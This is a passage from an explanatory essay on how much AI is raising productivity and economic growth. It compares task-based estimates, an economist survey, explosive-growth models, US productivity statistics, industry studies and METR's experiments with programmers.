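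That is about $200 billion of extra output a year by the end of the decade in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on harder tasks, and allowing for that lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%.

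The profitability step is the weakest. It removes more than three quarters of the exposed tasks based on a study of a different kind of AI, computer vision. A firm often has to build a computer-vision system for one purpose, whereas an office worker can use the same chatbot for dozens of tasks at no extra cost. Using the 23% figure also means assuming that the price of AI won't change for ten years.

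### Larger numbers from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) keeps Acemoglu's formula but replaces three of his inputs. The table below shows their changes one at a time. The first row is 0.70% instead of 0.66% because they put labour's share of the cost at 57%, slightly more than Acemoglu's final figures imply.

| | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years |
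|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.70% |
| With wider exposure | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.1% |
| And cheaper AI | 60% | 50% | 27% | 4.6% |
| And a larger saving | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

The estimate in the last row is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. The case for the second change is good. Computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, and if that continues, the computer-vision study projects that about half of the tasks will become profitable within ten years. The larger saving comes from including an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. Acemoglu had left out this experiment because the task was too narrow.

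The estimate is most sensitive to exposure, which is also the input with the least support. The 60% comes from a study of the human abilities that jobs require, which is a looser test than whether AI can halve the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel also acknowledge that it is a share of tasks, and they assume the share of GDP is similar. A more serious problem is that the inputs depend on each other. If a wider definition of exposure brings in tasks where AI helps less, the average saving should fall, but here it rises. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest plausible value for every input and 1.24 with the highest.

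Goldman Sachs published its estimate before either of these, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues reviewed 39 kinds of work activity in a US government database and judged that AI could do 13 of them, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. That came to a quarter of all work. Putting 25% into Acemoglu's calculation and dropping the profitability step raises his ten-year gain from 0.66% to 3.6%. Goldman's estimate of about 1.5 percentage points a year is still about four times larger over ten years. Part of the difference comes from Goldman's use of labour productivity, which rises by more than TFP when firms also invest in equipment. Most of the rest comes from Goldman's larger gain per worker.

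Hatzius and colleagues relied on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, whose productivity grew faster by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year. They applied a similar boost to workers whose jobs AI can partly do. They also assumed that AI would displace 7% of workers, most of whom would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. The firm studies are a weak basis for forecasting the whole economy, because firms that adopt a technology early are often those that were already improving fastest.

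Goldman's 1.5 points apply to a ten-year period that begins once about half of businesses use generative AI, so they are not a forecast for the next few years. In *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034. Besides slow adoption, its economists gave two reasons for the lower number. Their existing forecasts already included a normal amount of technological progress, so adding the full 1.5 points would count some of it twice, and underlying productivity growth had been slowing.

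### An estimate from conversations with Claude

The largest of these task-based estimates comes from Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025. Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimated how long each task would take a professional without AI, which averaged about 90 minutes, and how long it had taken the user with AI. The average saving was 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by the time and wages that go into each task across the US economy, assuming no savings on tasks outside the sample. If every worker who does these tasks adopts AI within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and TFP by about 1.1.

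Replacing Acemoglu's 27% saving with 80%, and changing nothing else, raises his estimated ten-year gain from 0.66% to about 2%. Anthropic's estimate is about five times that, partly because it has no profitability step. As *AI Economics* (2026) explains, Anthropic reasons that people who already use Claude for a task must have decided it is worth it. That is fair for the people in the sample, but the calculation extends their savings to everyone who does the same kind of task, including those who tried AI and gave up.

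Another reason is how the calculation treats very large time savings. Suppose a task takes a fifth of a worker's time and AI makes it five times as fast. If the worker spreads the saved time evenly over the whole job, 100 hours of work now takes 84, and output per hour rises by 19%. If the worker instead keeps spending a fifth of the time on that task and produces five times as much of it, and customers value the extra, output rises by 38%. Anthropic's method assumes the second case. That may be realistic for a lawyer who drafts contracts faster and can find clients for the extra ones, but not for a teacher who plans lessons faster, because the number of lessons to teach stays the same.

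Claude's time estimates are also uncertain. In a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, they ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did. But they are based only on the conversation, so they can miss time spent afterwards checking and correcting the result. Randomised experiments, which capture some of that time, have mostly found savings of 14% to 56%, though one found a loss.

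Anthropic revised the estimate in its January 2026 Economic Index report to deal with some of these problems. It discounted each saving by how often Claude succeeds at the task, which cut the gain from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for people using the chatbot and 1.0 for businesses using Claude through their own software. The gain fell to 0.8 and 0.6 when Anthropic also assumed that the tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another. When it assumed instead that workers can easily shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most, the gain was 2.2 to 2.6 points before the discount for failures.

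The estimate also depends heavily on which tasks are counted. The January report used a million conversations and ignored tasks that appeared fewer than 200 times. Without that cut-off, the estimated gain would have been about 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic chose the cut-off because it reproduced the earlier report's estimate of 1.8 points, so the agreement between the two reports is not further evidence for that figure. The low end of the revised range seems the most defensible. In TFP terms, it is about 0.4 to 0.5 points a year, slightly below Aghion and Bunel's central estimate.

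Economists can also estimate the gain without analysing individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year in Europe when factories electrified, and from 1.4% to 2.2% in the United States with computers and the internet, so they expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The economist Jonathan Haskel extrapolated from investment in software, data and other intangible assets. His central estimate, in a 2026 talk abstract from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, is up to 1 point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe. These figures are close to the higher task-based estimates, but the historical comparison depends on assuming that AI's effect will be comparable to that of electricity and computers, which is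 much of what the debate is about.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures cost savings on work that exists today and leaves out work that does not exist yet. Hatzius and colleagues cite research finding that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so an estimate based on savings on the tasks of 1940 would have missed all of their output. Acemoglu warns, however, that some of the new tasks AI creates could have negative social value, even if they add to GDP.

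Aghion and Bunel's estimate also leaves out any effect of AI on research, so they suggest it may be a lower bound. But they say it could also be too high, because a few large firms already control much of the computing power and data that AI needs, and could keep out new competitors who might put the technology to better use. They blame a similar concentration for part of the slowdown in growth after the internet boom.

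The most important omission for the next few years is improvement in the AI itself. Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, show why this matters even for tasks that AI has already taken over. A firm automates a task at about the point where a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so it saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting cheaper and better much faster than people do. In their account of the American private business sector, the shift of tasks to these faster-improving machines explains practically all past TFP growth. The exact split is somewhat doubtful because they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in which year, a method they call heroic. The mechanism is still a good reason to distrust any estimate that measures the saving once and holds it fixed.

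Acemoglu's savings figures come from experiments in 2022 and 2023, and Anthropic's calculation assumes that AI will be no better in 2035 than it was in 2025. In Goldman's alternative scenarios, the gain depends heavily on how difficult a task AI can do. If AI could manage only tasks like skimming a short article for its main point, the gain would be 0.3 points a year. The main estimate of 1.5 points assumes it can also do tasks like working out the interest cost of financing a new building. If it could analyse the cost of medical care across all US hospitals, the gain would be 2.9 points. The models of late 2026 are much closer to the third scenario than to the first.

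### What economists say when they can allow for everything

Forecasters who answer a survey can account for new work, research and better models as they see fit. For the survey described earlier, Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took about eight hours, and 147 people finished them. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers, plus 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference, but it can't correct for any other differences between the 3% who finished and the rest of those invited.

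The three scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by 2030, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance programmer, along with paralegals and customer service agents, and compresses years of research into months or days. Each scenario also includes robots, which in the rapid scenario can work in any home or factory. METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours, published in November 2026, suggest that AI has already passed the slow scenario in programming, though robots may take longer.

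Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45% to the slow scenario and 13% to the rapid one. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth, first all things considered and then assuming rapid progress.

| | 2025–2029, all considered | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, all considered | 2045–2049, if rapid |
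|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of nine forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions for the same years, most of which are near 2%. Under the rapid scenario, their forecasts imply an economy in 2050 that is 25% larger than they otherwise expect.

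The survey also asked about labour productivity, so its results can be compared directly with the task-based estimates. For 2030, the median economist forecast growth of 2.0% a year if AI progress is slow and 3.2% if it is rapid. For 2050, the forecasts were 2.0% and 4.0%. Rapid progress, meaning AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, would therefore add 1.2 points a year in 2030 and 2 points in 2050 compared with slow progress. Anthropic first estimated that the chatbots of 2025 would add 1.8 points. Slow adoption can partly explain why the 2030 forecast is lower than that, but by 2050 firms would have had twenty years to use the better technology. Either Anthropic's estimate was far too high, as its own revision suggests, or the economists are allowing very little for the difference between a chatbot and a machine that can do most jobs.

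One reason to doubt the economists' forecasts is that the survey page prominently displayed past growth rates, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have anchored respondents. According to their summary, respondents who expected the fastest growth mostly pointed to scientific breakthroughs. A few thought that American GDP might stop being a meaningful measure.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

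Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree about the AI, not about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in the forecasts. They had asked each person for a middle forecast, a low forecast with a 10% chance of being too high, and a high forecast with a 10% chance of being too low, both overall and for the rapid scenario. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, then used the probability that person gave to rapid progress to work out what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate.

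Most of the spread in the economists' pooled distributions for GDP growth in 2030 (78.7%) comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario. Another 4.9% comes from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, with 16.1% due to different views of growth within a scenario and 0.3% due to different views of how likely each scenario is. For 2050, the two disagreement shares are 19.4% and 0.3%.

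The contrast is large partly because these economists expect rapid AI progress to add little to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only about one point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Under the rapid scenario itself, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points. If two people both expected rapid AI progress to bring growth of 30% a year, but one gave it a 6.7% chance and the other 20%, their overall forecasts would differ by more than three and a half points. Almost all of that difference would come from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

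Cunningham's claim may therefore hold among people who build models of AGI, even though it fails for this sample. The survey was also poorly suited to detecting extreme views, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year in the pooled distributions to stop outliers from dominating. Respondents who assumed the rapid scenario may also have pictured different machines, so some of the 16.1% could reflect disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because most respondents described much the same thing in their written answers, with software ahead of robots.

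A separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, provides some further support for their conclusion. Its members gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the main sample had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. If beliefs about AI can change without changing growth forecasts, new benchmark results are unlikely to settle disagreements about productivity.

### Models of explosive growth

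The task formula does not produce 30% annual growth even with AGI as an input. Suppose AI takes over all cognitive work, which is 60% of the economy in the projection by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and cuts the labour cost of that work by 90%. With labour at 57% of total cost, the gain is about 31%, or about three percentage points a year over ten years. This figure is rough because the theorem behind the formula is reliable only for small changes, but it shows that the much larger forecasts must depend on something other than the formula.

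Forecasts of much faster growth rely on a feedback loop between output and ideas. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in a 2021 report on whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times its recent rate. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer. If AI can do what workers and researchers do, society can use more output to build more AI, and the loop starts again.

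A simple model shows how this works. In an ordinary economy, investment alone can't keep growth going, because each new machine needs people to work with it and the number of people hardly grows. If machines can do all the work, that limit disappears, and:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose the economy reinvests 25% of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year. If each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 5% a year. To grow by 30%, it would need each dollar of machines to produce $1.40. Even with full automation, explosive growth therefore requires AI systems and robots that pay for themselves within about a year.

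In *GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI model behind the forecast of 30% growth by 2035, investment buys computing power, which together with better algorithms makes AI more capable. More capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment and research. The model uses semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. This holds growth down when the researchers are human. If AI does the research, faster growth pays for more researchers, and growth can keep accelerating until something else runs short. The forecast depends on the assumption that AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research.

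Many economists are unconvinced even when they grant most of that assumption. The survey's rapid scenario comes close to it, yet no group's median forecast was anywhere near 30%. The most common reason economists gave was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Some added that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and a number doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth. The modellers can answer that this has never been tested, because no rich country has ever been able to manufacture workers. As for construction, GATE already makes rapid investment more expensive through what economists call adjustment costs. Slow adoption and slow building are better arguments against explosive growth by 2035 than against explosive growth at all. In a 2024 paper, Erdil, GATE's lead author, and Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth by 2100 only about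 even odds if AI that can replace most human labour exists, because regulation, physical limits or problems in controlling AI might prevent such growth.

Economists also object that the work AI can't do would hold back everything else. The strength of this objection depends on how much work is left. In the least favourable case, every product needs fixed proportions of each kind of work. If AI then does 90% of all work at almost no cost and people move into the remaining 10%, output can rise at most tenfold. Reaching that ceiling in twenty years would still mean growth of about 12% a year. If AI does only cognitive work and 40% of the economy remains physical, the ceiling is two and a half times today's output, or a little under 5% growth a year over the same period. AGI, as defined here, covers only cognitive work, so in this case it could arrive in 2030 and still not bring explosive growth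 until robots could do most of the physical work.

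## What do national productivity figures show?

A productivity gain as large as the ones Goldman Sachs and Anthropic forecast would eventually appear in official statistics. So far, US output per hour has grown at close to its long-run average rate, faster than in the 2010s but much slower than in a boom. The table gives growth rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. Nonfarm businesses make up most of the private economy.

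| Growth in output per hour | Nonfarm businesses | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026, revised | 2.4% | −0.1% |
| Yearly average since late 2019 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Yearly average, 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Long-run yearly average | 2.2% (since 1947) | 2.0% (since 1987) |

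The bureau annualises its quarterly rates, so the 4.9% figure is how much output per hour would grow in a full year at the third quarter's pace. It rose by about 1.2% in the quarter itself, half of the growth for the whole year. In the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of about 1.3%.

Productivity growth since late 2019 has been 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the 2007–2019 business cycle, but only 0.1 points faster than the average since 1947. The 2007–2019 cycle began with a financial crisis and was unusually weak. Recent growth looks like an acceleration or a return to normal, depending on the baseline.

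Manufacturing has contributed very little to the gains. The bureau measures manufacturing output differently, so the two columns are not strictly comparable, but the gains are clearly coming from elsewhere, mainly services, where output is harder to measure. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that statisticians often infer a service firm's output from its revenue. If a law firm uses AI and charges 20% less for the same work, and the statisticians miss the price cut, they will record a 20% fall in output.

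Revisions can be as large as the effects economists are trying to detect. The third-quarter figure rose by 1.3 points, almost entirely because output was higher than first thought. Mutikani (2026) reports that the estimate of GDP growth rose from 3.4% to 4.3%. For the second quarter, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a first estimate of 1.4%, since revised to 2.1%. Year-on-year growth is steadier because each quarter contributes only a fourth of it. The bureau's first estimate for the year to the third quarter, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points below the revised figure.

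### What else raises output per hour

Productivity moves with the business cycle. When demand picks up, firms often run their machines for longer and get more out of their existing staff before hiring more. Output per hour rises for a while, even though the firms have not found a better way of working.

The mix of workers also affects average productivity. Suppose a town has five restaurant workers who each produce $20 an hour and five engineers who each produce $80, for an average of $50. If three of the restaurant workers lose their jobs, the average rises to about $63, although nobody has become more productive. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that these two kinds of change probably explain most of the jump and fall in US productivity during the pandemic.

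More capital per worker is another cause, as in the trench-digging example. Growth accounting separates changes in capital and in the mix of workers from TFP. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series also corrects for how hard firms use their workers and machines.

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) used that series to break down productivity growth from early 2023 to mid-2026. Output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5% a year, one percentage point faster than in 2005–2022. Capital investment and heavier use of workers and machines contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP grew by 0.7% a year, up from 0.5%, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the acceleration. In the boom of 1996–2004, TFP grew by 2% a year.

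This is the best evidence against a large AI effect on efficiency up to mid-2026. It does not set an upper limit on AI's total contribution, because some of the new capital is AI servers and software. Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may credit a gain from AI to capital when it belongs in TFP, or the reverse.

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Syverson dates the acceleration to about the middle of 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small. Workers were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates around then, which may have moved people into more productive work. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly predates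 generative AI. Syverson acknowledges, though, that AI could now be helping to sustain the acceleration even if something else started it.

### AI spending and AI use

Building AI can raise GDP even if nobody becomes more efficient by using it. American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). But GDP counts only what a country produces, and much of this equipment comes from abroad.

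Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, of which $6 billion goes on imported servers and $4 billion on American construction. Investment rises by $10 billion, imports subtract $6 billion, and GDP rises by $4 billion. The builders also work more hours, so output per hour may hardly change.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. Soto and colleagues found that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth between the start of 2025 and early 2026, but imports cancelled much of that contribution in some quarters.

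AI spending can also displace other production. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) writes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, partly because construction workers are hard to find. He adds that computer prices, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Some of the extra spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computing power.

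In a growth-accounting study, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues credit software and AI with about half of the 2% average yearly growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) treats this as a sign that the effects of AI may be starting to appear. That seems generous, because the study's category includes ordinary business software and more than five of its eight years came before ChatGPT.

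### Have industries that use AI grown faster?

If AI is making firms more productive, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. The strongest result in favour comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the GDP figures. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared 61 private industries. They classed an industry as AI-intensive if it was in the quarter of sectors with the highest share of firms using AI in 2022.

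| Average yearly growth | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5% | −0.4% |
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The gap in TFP growth between AI-intensive and other industries widened by about 2.1 points, a statistically significant change. But about two fifths of the widening came from a slump in the other industries. For labour productivity, nearly all of the widening came from such a slump, since growth in the AI-intensive industries barely changed. The method assumes that the AI-intensive industries would also have slumped without AI. That is doubtful for 2022, when high energy prices probably hurt transport companies more than consultancies.

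The result also depends on which sectors are counted as AI-intensive. When Highfill and Samuels instead used the sectors with the most AI users in 2018, only one of the five sectors changed, with finance and insurance replacing education. The estimated TFP effect fell to 0.9 points and was no longer significant. The original estimate of 2.1 points also looks too large for the amount of AI in use. If 10% of the firms in an industry used AI, and they were no larger than the others, their TFP would have to grow about 20 points a year faster to produce such a gap.

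The link is weaker in later data. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that from late 2023 to mid-2025, industries with ten percentage points more AI adoption grew about two points a year faster. Adoption accounted for 19% of the variation between industries. This comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because some of the heaviest users, such as information companies, were growing faster long before they had generative AI. Adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s.

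Syverson ran a similar test with data up to 2025. He also found a positive link, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail weakens the link because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, but Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is risky. In Li's figures for 2024 and 2025, professional services raised their contribution more than any other industry, as we would expect if AI were raising productivity. The other industries that use AI heavily (information, finance and education) did not contribute more than they did before the pandemic.

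Output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Across the whole economy it rose by 2.2%. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the bank's data imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker. The extra six percentage points of growth could therefore add roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

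The information sector includes data centres and software publishers, so some of this growth may come from making and selling AI. A company that sells twice as much computing power with the same staff has doubled its own productivity, whether or not its customers become more productive. Highfill and Samuels note that economists came to attribute much of the TFP growth in the late-1990s boom to the production of information technology, with little evidence of wider spillovers to its users. AI could raise national productivity in the same way, but the task-based forecasts describe a different gain, from using AI in ordinary work.

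### Europe

Europe might be a useful comparison, since its firms can buy the same AI systems. Hazan reports that the share of European firms using AI rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years. Among large firms, 52% use AI, compared with 17% of small ones, and adoption in the leading countries is about ten times that in the slowest.

Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared output per hour in the major economies, using figures from before AI could have made much difference, and the United States already ranked highest. Its lead in the level of productivity is therefore not evidence of an AI effect. Slow growth in Europe would not rule out a gain from AI in the United States either. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, cited by Hazan, points out that the productivity surge from personal computers and the internet was largely confined to the United States, although Europeans bought them too.

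Haskel and his co-authors expect the same kind of gap with AI, and their forecast for Europe is about a third of their American one. They attribute the gap to Europe's smaller technology sector, lower investment per worker and slower reorganisation of firms. If they are right, a transatlantic difference in growth would reflect how well each economy uses AI more than what the technology can do.

### The dispute over an AI effect

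The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has made the best-known case for an AI effect. In February 2026 he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He argued that firms were moving from an investment phase, when spending on a new technology hides its benefits, to a "harvest phase". He relied partly on revised jobs figures, which Ma (2026) describes in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, productivity must have been higher.

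The revision is too small to give that argument much support. About 400,000 jobs is a quarter of one percent of American employment, so the revision alone would raise productivity by about a quarter of a percentage point. Brynjolfsson's estimate also proved too high. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* cites official data showing productivity growth of 2.2% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024. A slowdown in the year of the supposed take-off fits poorly with his account.

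The sceptics were not exactly right either. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, in The Economist, had estimated growth of only 1.9% for 2025. Its better point was that the gap between output and job growth, which had impressed the optimists, has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". By July he was arguing that the gains were visible only at technology companies. As Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*, he noted that profit margins at seven large technology companies had risen from about 15% to 25% since early 2023, while those at the other 493 S&P 500 companies had stayed near 10%. But margins are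 a poor test of productivity, because if every firm in an industry becomes more efficient, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to customers.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs, despite its optimistic long-run forecast, also found no meaningful relationship between the two across the economy. The economist Alex Imas, however, moved towards Brynjolfsson's view. He had thought that AI's gains were not yet showing in national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he adds that Jason Furman, another prominent economist, had come to agree with Brynjolfsson.

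Slok accepts that technology companies have gained, and Brynjolfsson says that many businesses still use AI in minimal ways while a small group of "power users" automates whole processes. They differ mainly on whether gains in a small part of the economy are already raising the national figure. The information sector's recent growth has strengthened Brynjolfsson's case since February, but the industry comparisons still show little sign that the gains have spread to ordinary users. Even after the strong third quarter, year-on-year growth is 2.4%, below the 2024 figure.

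Brynjolfsson himself wants several more periods of strong growth before calling it a trend. He also has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, an economist known for his pessimism about growth, on how much productivity will rise this decade (Marketplace, 2025).

### How long a faster trend takes to detect

Suppose trend growth in output per hour is 1.5% a year, and AI raises it to 2.5%. Suppose also that annualised quarterly growth rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two thirds of quarters fall within 3 points of the trend. A move from 2.1% in one quarter to 4.9% in the next, as in 2026, would then be ordinary.

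Averaging over more quarters reduces the noise, but slowly. With *n* quarters of data, the standard error of the average is 3 divided by the square root of *n*. By a common rule of thumb, a rise is distinguishable from chance if it is at least twice the standard error:

1 ≥ 2 × 3 / √n, so n ≥ 36 quarters, or nine years

Even then, a true one-point rise would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured rise is as likely to fall below one point as above it. For a four-in-five chance of detection, economists would need about 18 years. Larger effects take far less time to reach the even-odds point:

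| Rise in trend growth | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points (Haskel's forecast for Europe) | 100 years |
| 1 point | 9 years |
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs's estimate after wide adoption) | 4 years |
| 3 points | 1 year |
| 10 points | 1 quarter |

These numbers are rough. They are calculated as if the old trend were known exactly, which makes a change look easier to detect than it is. On the other hand, measurement errors in one quarter often reverse in the next, which shortens the wait. Economists can also look at industries separately instead of waiting for a clear trend in the national average.

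The acceleration Li measured is one point over 14 quarters, with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the trend had not changed, chance would produce a rise that large about one time in ten. Results from a more elaborate model are similarly inconclusive. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Abdelrahman and Foerster calculate the probability that the economy has switched from a slow-growth period to a fast one. Using data up to the end of 2025, they put it at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP.

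They also ran the model with data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The probabilities were rising, with labour productivity again ahead of TFP, but it was too early to tell from the model whether the boom would last. Today's mixed figures therefore fit both the early stage of an AI boom and a temporary upswing. They are much harder to reconcile with the explosive growth in some AGI models, because a rise of ten points or more would stand out within a quarter or two.

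## What do studies of workers and firms find?

A one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth would take about nine years to show up in national statistics. Researchers can measure AI's effects within months by comparing people who use it with similar people who don't, or the same people with and without it. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to gains of more than 50%. The results differ partly because some studies measure the time a task takes, while others measure the number of tasks finished, pay, or what people say about their own work.

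### METR's studies of programmers

The best-known experiment comes from METR, the nonprofit that estimates time horizons. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. Each programmer listed jobs the project needed done, such as fixing a bug. The jobs took about two hours on average, and a simulated coin toss decided for each of the 246 whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

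The experiment measured the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

AI increased the time these programmers took by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

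This is a better test than most because the tasks were written down before the coin toss. If Becker and colleagues had counted lines of code or finished changes, AI could have raised the count by making the code wordier or splitting the work into smaller pieces. But the design covers only jobs that a programmer would have listed anyway, so it misses work that people take on because AI has made it easy. The participants were also unusual, since they knew a large body of code intimately and so had less use for an assistant than a newcomer would. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was unhelpful in other settings or that later models would fail in this one.

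METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals for the change in time ran from −38% to +9% for the returning programmers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones, so neither group's gain is clearly different from zero. There is stronger evidence of a change between the two studies, from 19% more time with AI to 18% less. Judging by the two intervals, chance alone would produce a change that large only about one time in forty, although the first figure covers all 16 original programmers and the second only the ten who returned.

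By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but two hours with AI. Another finished none of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

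Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks, each of which would take ten hours by hand. AI would save her one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three. This would cut her total time from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If she keeps the three tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10%.

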